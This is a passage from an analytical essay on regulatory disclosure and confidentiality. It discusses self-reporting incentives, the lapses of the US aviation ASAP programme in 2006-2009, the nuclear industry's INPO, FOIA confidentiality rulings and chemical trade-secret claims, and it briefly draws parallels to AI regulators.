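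The offer also depends on the regulator continuing to look for firms that stay silent. If it cuts inspections until the chance of detection is 1%, the largest penalty it can impose without discouraging reports falls from $100,000 to $10,000. For a near miss that nobody outside the plant could have noticed, the chance of detection may be close to zero, and almost any penalty would keep the firm quiet. This fits Etienne's finding that most of the chemical incidents in the French database were ones outsiders could very likely have noticed. It is also a good reason for the immunity that aviation regulators have offered people who report their own errors.

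Kaplow and Shavell's condition covers only the regulator's penalty, but a report can also lead to lawsuits. Suppose injured neighbours will sue for $500,000 if the violation becomes known. A firm that reports then pays the $500,000 for certain, plus whatever the regulator charges. A firm that stays silent has a 10% chance of paying $1.5 million, or $150,000 on average. Reporting is the worse choice even if the regulator charges nothing. With these figures, waiving the whole penalty no longer makes reporting worthwhile once the expected lawsuits cost more than about $111,000. The regulator can keep the report confidential, but then the neighbours do not learn what happened to them.

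A firm also has to know about a problem before it can report it. An essay in ProMarket argues that bank staff hide bad decisions because they expect to lose their jobs if the bank tells its regulators. Managers at a bank with 250,000 employees cannot watch them all. The essay describes a trader who left old prices on falling mortgage securities to avoid showing a loss, and who was not discovered until several controls had failed.

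Even a firm that asks permission can be found to have broken the rules. According to the essay, a bank asked the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in about 2015 whether one of its trades was within the rules. The New York Fed found nothing wrong, but the Federal Reserve Board reviewed the case and ruled the trade illegal. The essay proposes a reward for very early disclosure, some punishment for very late disclosure and a much larger punishment if supervisors find the problem themselves. This is close to Kaplow and Shavell's advice, but it also takes into account when the firm discloses. The essay's evidence is a handful of anecdotes about financial losses, which show how fear could silence staff but not how often it does.

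### What Australian nursing homes showed

Feldman notes that researchers have studied how trust affects regulation much more than how regulation affects trust. Most of the evidence on trust comes from observing regulators at work, although randomised experiments are possible, as one on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed.

The most detailed studies cover 410 Australian nursing homes in the late 1980s. Researchers interviewed the head of each home and compared the answers with its official compliance record. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) found some evidence that homes complied better if their managers thought violations were likely to be detected. Compliance did not vary with how likely or how severe managers expected punishment to be. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), which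 followed the homes over time, again found partial support for the effect of detection.

These results count against the view that firms comply mainly because penalties are severe. However, the regulators had only a narrow range of sanctions, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a very severe one. If detection is what matters, a regulator that loses a firm's cooperation learns less, and managers who realise this have less reason to comply.

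In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai asked whether firms reward trust or exploit it. They found that compliance improved after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. They concluded that regulators should start with dialogue and trust, and escalate when a firm abuses that trust.

The causation could run the other way, because managers who were already improving their homes may have earned more trust. Inspectors also acted with more distrust towards homes they thought were at risk of slipping into poor care. Since inspectors produced the compliance ratings, a friendly visit may also have led to a higher rating. The finding makes it less likely that firms generally take advantage of trust, but it doesn't prove that trust made homes safer.

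Rickwood and Braithwaite (1994), in *Why Openness with Health Inspectors Pays*, found that high-quality nursing homes tended to be open with inspectors, while poor ones tended to be secretive. They also found that sharing information freely helped inspectors improve the quality of care. Good homes have less to hide, which must explain part of the pattern. The study is still some of the most direct evidence that regulators do their job better when firms talk to them, although it concerns the quality of care in general and not accidents.

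### Firms that turned themselves in

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies something like Kaplow and Shavell's advice. Its Audit Policy lowers fines for firms that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. The agency has described the policy's record as a success.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) were skeptical. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, they compared the violations that firms disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. Firms were more likely to disclose reporting mistakes and less likely to disclose illegal emissions. This is consistent with the calculation Kaplow and Shavell suggest firms make, since a serious violation can bring lawsuits and expensive repairs that a reduced fine does not cover. It also resembles the behavior of the French chemical plant, which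 readily admitted small faults but did not disclose two runaway reactions.

A regulator can learn something about a firm even when the firm confesses only to a minor violation. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short studied US facilities that had committed to police themselves. On average, the facilities then had fewer abnormal events that resulted in toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. Both effects were strong at facilities with clean compliance records, but the researchers found no evidence of either at facilities with worse records. In the version published in 2011, they reported that firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved both their compliance and their environmental performance.

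Pollution events are much closer to a safety outcome than an inspector's rating is, so this is the strongest evidence here that self-reporting goes with less harm. But the facilities chose to take part. A company that had just hired a better safety manager might have disclosed a violation and had fewer spills, without the disclosure causing the improvement. Disclosure is still a useful signal for a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, but because the facilities chose to take part, it is harder to tell whether encouraging more firms to report would prevent accidents.

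The difference between clean and problematic records also suggests that regulators have reason to inspect a self-reporting firm less if its record is good, but not simply because it has filed a report. Even a good record can mislead, as the French plant's did.

### Does the pyramid work?

*What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, is a systematic review of attempts to deter corporate crime. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, quotes its conclusion that a mixture of interventions is likely to have the biggest effect, while single strategies have little or none. The review supports combining persuasion with punishment, but it does not show that regulators should use them in the order the pyramid prescribes. It also measures compliance, in the form of corporate offending, so it does not show whether fewer people were hurt.

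Jeroen van der Heijden, a scholar of regulation, tested the approach more directly. He started with over 1,000 journal articles that cite *Responsive Regulation* and found only 30 that measured how well its approach performs. His summary of the review, *Responsive regulation (4)* on Regulatory Frontlines, counts 24 separate cases in those articles. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, either there was no difference or the result depended heavily on how people applied or experienced the approach, or on other reforms.

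That record is weak for such an influential idea, but it doesn't refute it. Many of the studies took place within five years of the change they were assessing, and half of the positive ones gave no figures. Van der Heijden singles out higher tax revenue in Florida, energy savings by Chinese firms and modestly better compliance with human rights standards among garment makers as successes. None of these is a reduction in accidents, so a safety regulator has to infer the benefits largely by analogy.

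### When escalation provokes defiance

Critics of the pyramid object that punishment can make an uncooperative firm worse. Van der Heijden found studies in which harsh enforcement made sceptical firms more sceptical, and others in which a formal approach backfired beyond a certain point. Firms that do not know the rules well may experience escalation as bullying. In *The role of trust in nurturing compliance*, Murphy surveyed 2,292 taxpayers accused of avoidance and concluded that threats and legal coercion can sometimes fail to gain compliance, and that people defer more willingly to an authority they think is fair. She studied taxpayers, not firms running hazardous plants, where several managers may have to agree before the firm complies.

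After a mining disaster in New South Wales, political pressure led the mines inspectorate to replace its traditional policy of advising and persuading with a much tougher one based on deterrence. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, concluded from fieldwork that the old approach could result in regulatory capture and that the new one could be "equally counterproductive". Inspectors and mining companies dealt with each other constantly, and they needed trust to do so constructively.

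Defenders of the pyramid can fairly reply that the inspectorate did not follow it. The inspectorate changed its policy for the whole industry because of a disaster, instead of responding to each mine's conduct as tit-for-tat requires. To a mine with a good record, this amounted to cheating by the agency. But if political pressure after a disaster regularly has this effect, the pyramid is likely to fail just when safety gets the most attention.

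Van der Heijden advises explaining the ladder to firms at the start, so that they don't see a later fine as a betrayal, and training inspectors to apply it consistently. He also notes that an early penalty can sometimes help by showing that the regulator is serious. Gezelius (2019) argues in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* that tit-for-tat is most likely to succeed where the law matches what the community already thinks is right. A fishing crew or a maintenance team that regards a rule as pointless will probably see punishment for breaking it as unfair, even if the inspector began politely.

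### Agencies that cannot climb

A regulator also needs enforcement options at every level of severity, and many regulators lack some of them. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that gradual escalation has proved hard to put into practice. Inspectors may pursue easy cases and avoid hard ones, where a mistake would be more embarrassing. A firm with good lawyers may therefore face less enforcement than a small firm with a minor violation. Different bodies may also control different penalties. An inspector may be able to issue a warning, but only a court can impose a serious penalty, and the court may not see the case as the next step in the inspector's long dealings with the firm.

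Where the rule of law is weak, firms may see a regulator that starts gently as one they can manipulate. Van der Heijden suggests that regulators there may need to be tough from the start, which reverses the pyramid's usual order.

Braithwaite acknowledges that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations. He proposes "networked escalation", in which a weak regulator brings in other organisations to apply pressure it cannot apply alone. This may be the only option for some regulators in rich countries too. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has no power to compel developers, so any escalation would have to come from Parliament, another regulator or the developer's customers.

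## Voluntary error reporting in aviation and what happened when it lapsed

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) encourages US airline staff to report their own mistakes, including ones that nobody else saw. A pilot who reports an error through the programme normally escapes punishment by both the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Between 2006 and 2008 the programme stopped for pilots at four airlines because unions and employers could not agree on how far this protection went.

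### From a report to a fix

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the current procedure, which is much the same as it was during the lapses. A pilot who has climbed past an assigned altitude, for example, files a report with the airline's programme manager. The manager sends it to an event review committee, which consists of a representative of airline management, a representative of the pilots' union and an FAA inspector. Mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers can report in the same way if their employer has a programme for them.

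The committee first decides whether to accept the report. It excludes reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, along with reckless or intentional violations. The older guidance gives the example of a first officer who claimed to have finished the outside inspection of an aircraft but had not checked the top of the wing for ice. The flight ended in an emergency landing. Members decide by consensus, meaning that each can accept the result even if some would have preferred another. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the inspector decides.

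Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the pilot, and the airline may not use the report to discipline anyone. The committee can still require retraining, and a pilot who does not complete it loses the protection. If the problem extends beyond one pilot, such as a confusing checklist, the committee recommends that the responsible department make a change. The airline can refuse, but the programme manager records why. These protections cover only individuals, and airlines disclose their own violations through a separate programme, which Southwest Airlines misused.

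Some fixes come from combining data from many airlines. The FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011) describes a study of a rise in cockpit alerts warning pilots that they were too close to the ground. Analysts found several causes, including differences in the warning equipment and the way officials calculated the lowest altitudes to which controllers could direct aircraft. A joint FAA-industry team then had those altitudes re-evaluated at airports near high ground and recommended newer warning software. An airline looking only at its own reports would have struggled to separate these causes.

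### Four programmes stop

American Airlines started the first programme in 1994 as an experiment. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) blames the later lapses on a feature that the rules kept from that experiment. Each agreement expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it. Either side in a labour dispute could therefore end the programme by not signing, and the renewal date could easily fall during contract talks.

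Delta's pilots withdrew in December 2006. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, gives the fullest explanation. The union objected that Delta was ordering check rides (tests of a pilot's flying) for pilots who had filed reports. Delta's managers told the auditors that the union wanted these pilots left alone and thought it wrong even to interview them. The Air Line Pilots Association said that many pilots saw any such action as punishment, though an airline can see a check ride as a safety measure.

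American's programme ended in October 2008, during contract negotiations. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008) blamed distrust between labour and management. According to NBC DFW, the pilots' union accused American of using the programme to discipline captains for unintentional lapses. American replied that it had been willing to continue under the existing terms and that the union had refused. The auditors found that the two sides were stuck on the fairly narrow question of whether American could discipline a pilot who had reported an event if it had learned of the event some other way.

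The programmes at Comair and US Airways lapsed late in 2008 after similar disagreements.

| Airline | Pilots' programme stopped | Programme returned |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | December 2006 | January 2009 |
| American | October 2008 | March 2009 |
| Comair | Late 2008 | About May 2009 |
| US Airways | Late 2008 | By May 2009 |

Delta's new agreement resembled the one at Northwest Airlines, with which it had merged in October 2008. An editorial in AeroSafety World (2009) listed mergers among the events that set managers and unions against each other, but this merger seems to have given Delta a working model to copy. ISHN's *Delta rejoins Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) reported that the FAA then urged American and US Airways to follow. The programme was voluntary, so the FAA could do little else. Its urging may have helped, because Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement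 of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) credited the FAA with keeping attention on the issue. Comair rejoined last, in the same month as the audit, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*.

### What the regulator lost

The unions were in dispute with the airlines, not the FAA, but the FAA still stopped receiving the pilots' reports. Its inspector could see them only as a member of a committee that the airline and the union both had to agree to. The FAA could therefore lose the reports even if it kept all its promises to pilots, because it could not guarantee how their employers would behave.

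Some safety information remained available. American pointed out that pilots could still use a confidential reporting system run by NASA, the US space agency. NASA removes anything that identifies the airline, so the FAA could learn from the system that pilots were misreading a chart, but not at which airline. In January 2009 American also started a reporting programme for more than 18,000 flight attendants, while its pilots still had none. Flight data recordings come from a separate programme that never had a renewal rule. They show what an aircraft did, but seldom why the crew acted as they did.

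The FAA had also made poor use of the reports it did get. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, some inspectors received them weeks after the event. The quarterly summaries that inspectors sent to headquarters typically gave the number of reports but not what they were about. One airline's staff filed 310 reports in a quarter, and the summary listed three safety improvements but didn't describe the remaining reports. At another airline, pilots kept missing checklist items for three quarters in a row.

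So the FAA lost little national analysis, because it was hardly doing any. The loss was mostly local, in the committee meetings where an inspector could hear about a problem and press for a fix. If the airline with 310 reports was typical, an airline would have lost about 500 reports and five improvements during a five-month lapse. That is a rough guess based on one airline in one quarter.

### Why the effect on safety is unknown

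The published figures do not show how many reports pilots at the four airlines filed before, during and after the lapses. AviationPros' *Looking for the Big ASAP Success Story* gives a national total of about 220,000 reports in the four years from October 2008, growing by 20% a year. If the growth was steady, staff filed about 41,000 in the first year and 71,000 in the fourth. This series begins in the month American's programme stopped, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. The number of programmes also rose, from nearly 170 to more than 250, which probably explains much of the growth. The totals do suggest that the lapses did not deter airline staff across the country from reporting.

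The auditors could not fill the gap. When they tried to examine the airlines' records for another purpose, to find out how often committees accepted reports about accidents, confidentiality rules stopped them. The FAA had no national data they could use instead.

Nobody has shown that the lapses caused an accident or made one more likely, and accident figures were unlikely to reveal such an effect. Suppose an airline has a 5% chance of a fatal crash in a year, and losing its pilots' reports doubles that. Over a five-month lapse, the chance of a crash would rise from about 2% to about 4%, so the airline would still probably not have one. Fatal crashes can also happen while a programme is running. A Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, killing 49 people, two years before the airline's programme lapsed.

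The argument that the lapses did harm therefore depends on the fixes the reports had been producing. That seems to me a reasonable basis for concern, but it doesn't show how much risk the lapses added.

### Where the 98% came from

Defenders of immunity for people who report errors have often relied on an estimate of how much information would be lost without it. In October 2008, Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Calls for Stronger Protection of Volunteered Aviation Safety Information* (2008) said that, "by most estimates", nearly 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would become unavailable if participants faced prosecution and reprisal. The Foundation did not say who had made the estimates or how. It was campaigning at the time for a law to keep such reports out of court, after a judge had ordered the release of Comair's reports.

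Four months later the Foundation's magazine, AeroSafety World, attributed the figure to "the Foundation and others", again without naming a study. In June 2009 John O'Brien, a member of the Foundation's executive committee, asked the Senate for the same legal protection but did not use the figure (*Statement of John O'Brien*, 2009).

The figure is best read as an experienced organisation's way of saying "nearly all". People interviewed by an independent team that reviewed the FAA in 2008 made a weaker claim, that "the majority" of the information would never surface without voluntary disclosure. The evidence that fear keeps people quiet is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage. When the FAA asked airlines about the difficulties of running ASAP, the most common answer, given in 19 of about 91 responses, was persuading employees that it was safe to take part. GAO, the US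 Congress's audit agency, also found in 2010 that concern about sanctions deterred participation in voluntary programmes.

The lapses did not test the estimate either, because closing a programme ends all reports through it, whatever each pilot would have chosen to do. A test would need a programme that stayed open while its protection weakened. It would also need to measure separately the effect of each threat combined in the 98% figure, since a pilot who would risk extra training might not risk a criminal trial.

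### How far immunity should go

The official rules never offered unconditional protection, and unions signed agreements that excluded drunkenness and falsification. Unions and airlines disagreed about honest mistakes. Unions didn't want airlines to discipline pilots who admitted one or, at Delta, to give them extra tests. Airlines wanted to be able to retrain pilots who needed it and to act on what they had found out for themselves.

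At the time, if a pilot's report was the only evidence of an error, the FAA closed the case without action and the airline could not discipline the pilot. If there was other evidence, such as a controller having seen the error on radar, the FAA issued a warning notice or a letter of correction, and the airline could require training.

This distinction makes sense under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, which ties the penalty for a reported violation to the chance of detection. Granting full immunity for a mistake that only the pilot knows about gives up little, because the mistake would have gone unpunished without the report. If the airline already knows, immunity yields only the pilot's explanation, which is still useful but less valuable. But a pilot deciding whether to report often can't tell who else noticed, and a pilot whom the airline later disciplines on "independent" evidence may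 find it hard to check that the evidence really was independent. These uncertainties can discourage pilots from reporting even if the rule looks fair to a lawyer.

The auditors were worried about a case from January 2006, in which a mechanic at El Paso airport in Texas was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots filed a report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. The FAA's member of the committee had once flown for the same airline. The pilots received warning letters, and FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty for the airline. Another FAA inspector, who thought the pilots had been reckless, complained to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, and the complaint led to the audit.

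The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from the programme, since investigators would examine them anyway. The FAA refused, arguing that staff might be more candid with a committee they trusted than with federal investigators. The auditors replied that aviation professionals would know they had a duty to be candid with investigators. This reply is weak because the programme assumes that duty is not enough. The auditors' better objection was that a committee inspector with old ties to the airline could forgive a serious violation with little outside scrutiny.

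The auditors also warned that people had come to see ASAP as an amnesty. In FAA surveys, 50% of respondents said so in 2005, 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007. The 2006 survey had only 12 participants, so the changes from year to year may mean little.

### The programme since 2009

The FAA has since strengthened its own protection. In October 2015 it stopped issuing even warning letters for reports that a committee accepts. Under a 2018 law, reports are presumed to qualify for acceptance, although a committee can still exclude one after reviewing it.

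Under the FAA's 2020 guidance, the parties still review each programme every two years, but it no longer expires if they fail to agree. American's flight safety manager had argued in 2009 that the problems would probably never have arisen without the renewal rule. The safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association opposed dropping the rule, because people change jobs and their replacements have to build trust again.

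A dispute like the one at American could still happen. Any party may withdraw from ASAP at any time and for any reason, and an employer may still discipline a pilot on evidence it obtained independently. Corporate Compliance Insights quotes a 2015 FAA legal opinion to the same effect. However, airlines must now have a confidential reporting system for staff as part of their safety management, whether or not they use ASAP. If pilots withdrew today, their airline would have to give them another way to report to management. An FAA inspector would not necessarily take part in reviewing those reports, so the FAA could lose more than the airline would.

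In January 2009, the programme had 172 agreements and 73 participating airlines. By March 2021, there were 767 programmes at 262 operators, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021).

The main recent change came in January 2026, when the FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to Support Corporate Safety Management* (2026) introduced a corporate version of the program. A single agreement can now cover all of a company's employees, or several airlines with the same owner, though each airline keeps its own committee. This saves paperwork, but in 2009 separate agreements let American's flight attendants start reporting while its pilots were in dispute. The notice provides for one airline leaving a shared agreement but has no rule for a single union leaving.

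The notice expires in January 2027, and the FAA plans to move its contents into permanent guidance before then. In October 2026 the corporate version was optional and the 2020 guidance still applied, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2026). The same page lists the FAA and the employer as required partners and unions as optional, so an airline could in principle run a programme without its pilots' union. However, pilots who distrusted the airline would have little reason to use it.

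## Confidential submissions: what secrecy gains and costs

An airline pilot's error report can interest lawyers, journalists and rival airlines as well as the FAA. Immunity from punishment doesn't keep the report from these outsiders, so a regulator that wants firms to be candid can also promise to keep what it learns secret.

Suppose a firm finds a fault in its plant. If the fault became public, the firm would expect to lose $5 million to lawsuits, $2 million to bad publicity and $1 million because rivals could use the information. The regulator would also order $2 million of repairs. The firm values the benefits of telling the regulator, such as technical help and goodwill, at $3 million. It would therefore lose $7 million overall by reporting the fault publicly, so it would keep quiet. It would report the fault if it could do so confidentially, because it would then gain $1 million.

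A promise of secrecy can also fail in this illustrative example. If the repairs cost $4 million, the firm stays silent even when it fully trusts the promise, because secrecy doesn't remove the cost of regulatory action. With the cheaper repairs, it stays silent if it thinks the chance of a leak is more than one in eight. Secrecy therefore works best for facts that are embarrassing but cheap to act on. If acting on the information would be expensive, the firm will also want the regulator to promise not to do so, and some regulators have come close to promising that.

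### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that meeting the regulator's requirements was not enough and urged the nuclear industry to police its own standards of excellence. That year the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has no legal authority over them. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) describes how INPO dealt with the US nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

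INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other utilities. At the time of GAO's review, the teams came about every 17 months and judged plants against standards higher than the legal minimum. INPO also gives each plant a private rating. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of the institute, describes closed meetings at which chief executives learned how one another's plants had done. The head of a badly rated plant had to face the people whose opinion mattered most to him. They cared about his plant because a serious accident there could ruin the business for all of them, which is what the title refers to.

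Insurance adds some financial pressure. INPO gave its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that has considered the ratings when setting premiums. The plants' liability insurers did not get the reports.

INPO officials told GAO that publishing the reports would make plant staff less candid with inspectors, and that a utility facing public criticism would defend itself and aim only to meet the legal requirements. GAO did not test these claims, which come from the organisation that benefits from secrecy. They do fit the behaviour of managers at the French chemical plant that Etienne studied, who told their parent company about two runaway reactions but did not tell the state.

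Rees thought that peer pressure needed the backing of a regulator. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, which helped to force out the company's top executives.

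INPO's effect on safety is hard to isolate because the NRC was strengthening its own oversight in the same years, and every nuclear utility had joined the institute, leaving Rees no outsiders to compare with members. The arrangement may also be hard to copy. Writing in an LSE magazine in 2015, Etienne used the term "safe spaces" for settings where firms can discuss failures without repercussions. Most have been short-lived or have worked unevenly, and he called US nuclear power and civil aviation exceptions. He thought safe spaces did best in industries with stable technology and few companies. Chlorine producers, for example, shared lessons from incidents in the 1980s and became considerably more reliable, but from the 1990s the chemical industry fragmented and the people who wanted to share lost influence.

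### Critical Mass and Argus Leader

INPO also analyses equipment failures and other events at nuclear plants, and sends reports to the industry on those that could happen at other plants. It voluntarily gave the NRC copies on condition that the agency would not release them without INPO's consent. The Critical Mass Energy Project, an arm of the advocacy group Public Citizen, requested the reports from the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The NRC refused and the group sued, as Cowen summarises in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

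The Act exempts commercial information that is "confidential", but does not define the word. Since the 1970s, courts had asked whether releasing the information was likely to substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it, or to impair the government's ability to obtain such information in future. Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* sets out both parts of this test. In 1990 a district judge found that the NRC would be less effective if it could not keep its promise to INPO.

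In August 1992 the full federal appeals court in Washington also ruled for the NRC, by seven votes to four, but it changed the test. The majority treated information that companies volunteer differently from information that agencies compel, because a company with a legal duty to report must keep reporting even if the agency publishes what it sends, while a volunteer can stop. The court held that volunteered information is confidential if the supplier does not customarily release it to the public. INPO shared its reports only within the industry, so they qualified. The NRC no longer had to prove that publication would do harm.

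The advocacy group pointed out that the NRC could have ordered the industry to hand over the reports, so an agency and an industry that both preferred secrecy could get it by agreeing to call the submission voluntary. The majority replied that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the dissent. She wanted to keep the old test because under the new one judges would accept a company's habit of secrecy without checking whether it was reasonable.

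The majority was probably right that the prospect of disclosure can discourage companies from volunteering information. The NRC might have obtained the reports by ordering INPO's members to supply them, but utilities that expected publication could have written less in them. Still, a test based on whether a company customarily keeps such information private protects a company that is secretive out of habit as fully as one that would stop cooperating if the information were released.

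The Supreme Court went further in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops took in food stamps. The department refused, so the newspaper sued and won in the district court. According to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020), the department decided not to appeal, so a grocery trade association intervened and appealed instead. The association won. SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* reports that the court held, six to three, that information is confidential where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

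The ruling ended the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Ginsburg, dissented in part and would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business. The court left open whether information can be confidential if the government has given no assurance of secrecy. For newer requests, a 2016 amendment also requires an agency to foresee harm from releasing information before withholding it, and judges have disagreed over how much this requirement adds.

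Under the 1992 decision, a company could get stronger protection by volunteering information than by waiting for an order. Since the 2019 ruling, the same definition has covered both, which weakens that reason to volunteer and may have reduced cooperation. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies now volunteer less.

### A promise the regulator could not keep

These cases were about the government's copy of a document. A company usually keeps its own, and people who sue the company can ask a court to order it to produce that copy.

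In 2006, a flight operated by the regional airline Comair crashed at Lexington after its pilots tried to take off from the wrong runway. In the lawsuits that followed, a court ordered Comair to release reports that its pilots had filed under the voluntary reporting programme, and a federal district judge upheld the order in 2008. According to AeroSafety World, the judge ruled that Congress could have passed a law to keep such reports confidential but had never done so. Congress had restricted what the FAA could release, but this did not protect an airline's own files.

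Another federal judge had reached a different result in 1997, giving American Airlines' reports limited protection from litigants after a crash near Cali, Colombia, so airlines couldn't predict how a court would rule. In the example of the firm with the faulty plant, a one-in-eight chance of exposure was enough to keep the firm silent. An airline looking at two conflicting rulings could reasonably have feared that its own chance of exposure was higher.

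However, the Comair ruling did not visibly reduce the number of reports, since the national total kept growing. Pilots may have cared more about losing their jobs or licences than about lawsuits against their employer.

The Flight Safety Foundation wanted Congress to protect the reports as it already protected transcripts of cockpit voice recordings. That would have made the promise of confidentiality to pilots more reliable, but it would have put people suing an airline at some disadvantage. After a crash, relatives of the dead have good reason to ask whether pilots had already warned the airline about the mistake that caused it, and the airline's confidential reports may be the only place to find out.

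### What secrecy costs

Confidentiality can also leave the public knowing less about what the regulator thinks. When the NRC spots a problem that could affect several plants, it normally sends the industry a notice that anyone can read. GAO found that on about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In February 1990, for instance, NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, but they dropped it when INPO sent out its own report.

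Plant operators got the warning with or without an NRC notice, and the NRC was issuing about 90 other notices a year. Much of the factual detail was already public in the event reports that plants must file. But the public did not learn that the NRC thought the problem might be widespread. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even if INPO had addressed the same problem.

Secrecy also limited how the NRC could use INPO's evaluations. Its inspectors could read the reports at the plant, but under the agency's manual they were not to take possession of them, copy them for colleagues or base regulatory action on them. This helped keep the reports out of the agency's files, where a public records request might reach them, but it also meant the NRC did not normally track whether a utility had fixed the problems INPO found. Until August 1990 the NRC largely let each inspector decide whether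 to read the reports. It tightened the rule after members of Congress complained that staff had not reviewed some INPO reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire before the NRC gave the plant a full-power licence.

NRC staff told GAO that they had lost little by this, because INPO's findings were very general and resident inspectors already knew about any serious problems. They could not name a case where an evaluation had led them to pursue a safety issue. If they were right, keeping the evaluations secret did very little to inform the regulator. Its main benefit was that utilities were franker with one another. That can still make plants safer, but it is a different reason for secrecy than giving the government access to information.

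Outsiders could do little to check what the staff said. Public Citizen later obtained 56 INPO reports and evaluations and compared them with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas the institute evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Public Citizen campaigned against nuclear power. INPO also held plants to a higher standard than the law did, so some of the problems it criticized would not have been violations. But if the reports had been public from the start, the NRC and its critics could have argued about specific plants in public.

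A regulator may also start to rely on inspections that nobody outside the industry can examine. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was doing so in 1991, but the agency had moved in that direction earlier. After carrying out 10 special inspections of plant management in 1981, the NRC cut the number to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. The loss may not have been great, because one such inspection, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1984, gave no warning of the equipment failures that later disabled a cooling water system there.

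In Britain, confidential meetings in the chemical and oil industries have put regulators in a similar position. Etienne found that when a regulator attended meetings of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. An inspector who used an admission to target the plant it came from would lose access to later meetings. Firms had in effect removed the one risk they still face when they disclose problems in secret, which is that the regulator will act against them. Etienne still saw some value in the meetings, because safety managers might make changes when they returned to their firms.

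Secrecy can also stop other firms from learning about safety problems. INPO avoids this by circulating its event reports to all its members, but if a company tells a regulator about a design flaw in confidence, the regulator may be unable to warn the company's competitors. Even in the British meetings, some companies withheld what they knew about the causes of incidents because they considered it a commercial advantage.

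### When companies claim too much

A company that can get secrecy just by requesting it has little reason to request it only when necessary. The US Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, requires a company to notify the EPA before it makes a new chemical, and lets it mark information in the notice as confidential. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), GAO reported that about 95% of these notices contained some information claimed as confidential.

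The 95% figure does not show how many of the claims were unjustified. It includes any notice in which the company wanted to hide even a single production figure, and a new chemical is the kind of product a competitor would like to copy. The EPA's challenges are better evidence. It challenged only about 14 submissions a year, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. The EPA presumably picked the most doubtful ones, so the rest may have been sounder, but companies evidently made claims they were not prepared to defend.

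Some of these claims hid safety information. The law did not let companies keep health and safety studies secret, but they could often claim the chemical's name as confidential. The public could then read that a substance had harmed laboratory animals without learning which substance it was. In 2016 Congress required companies to justify most claims when they make them and put a 10-year limit on many claims. It also required the EPA to review all claims that hide a chemical's identity once it is on the market, and a quarter of most others. The EPA needs staff to review claims, and without review it cannot tell whether a company is protecting a trade secret or hiding embarrassing information.

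Coglianese and colleagues accept some of these disadvantages of secrecy. They argue that US administrative law treats openness almost as if it had no drawbacks, and that regulators need "some degree of opacity" to learn what firms know. California similarly let AI developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. The United States recently came close to testing how much information a regulator would lose without such protection.

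### The lapse of the cyber-threat law

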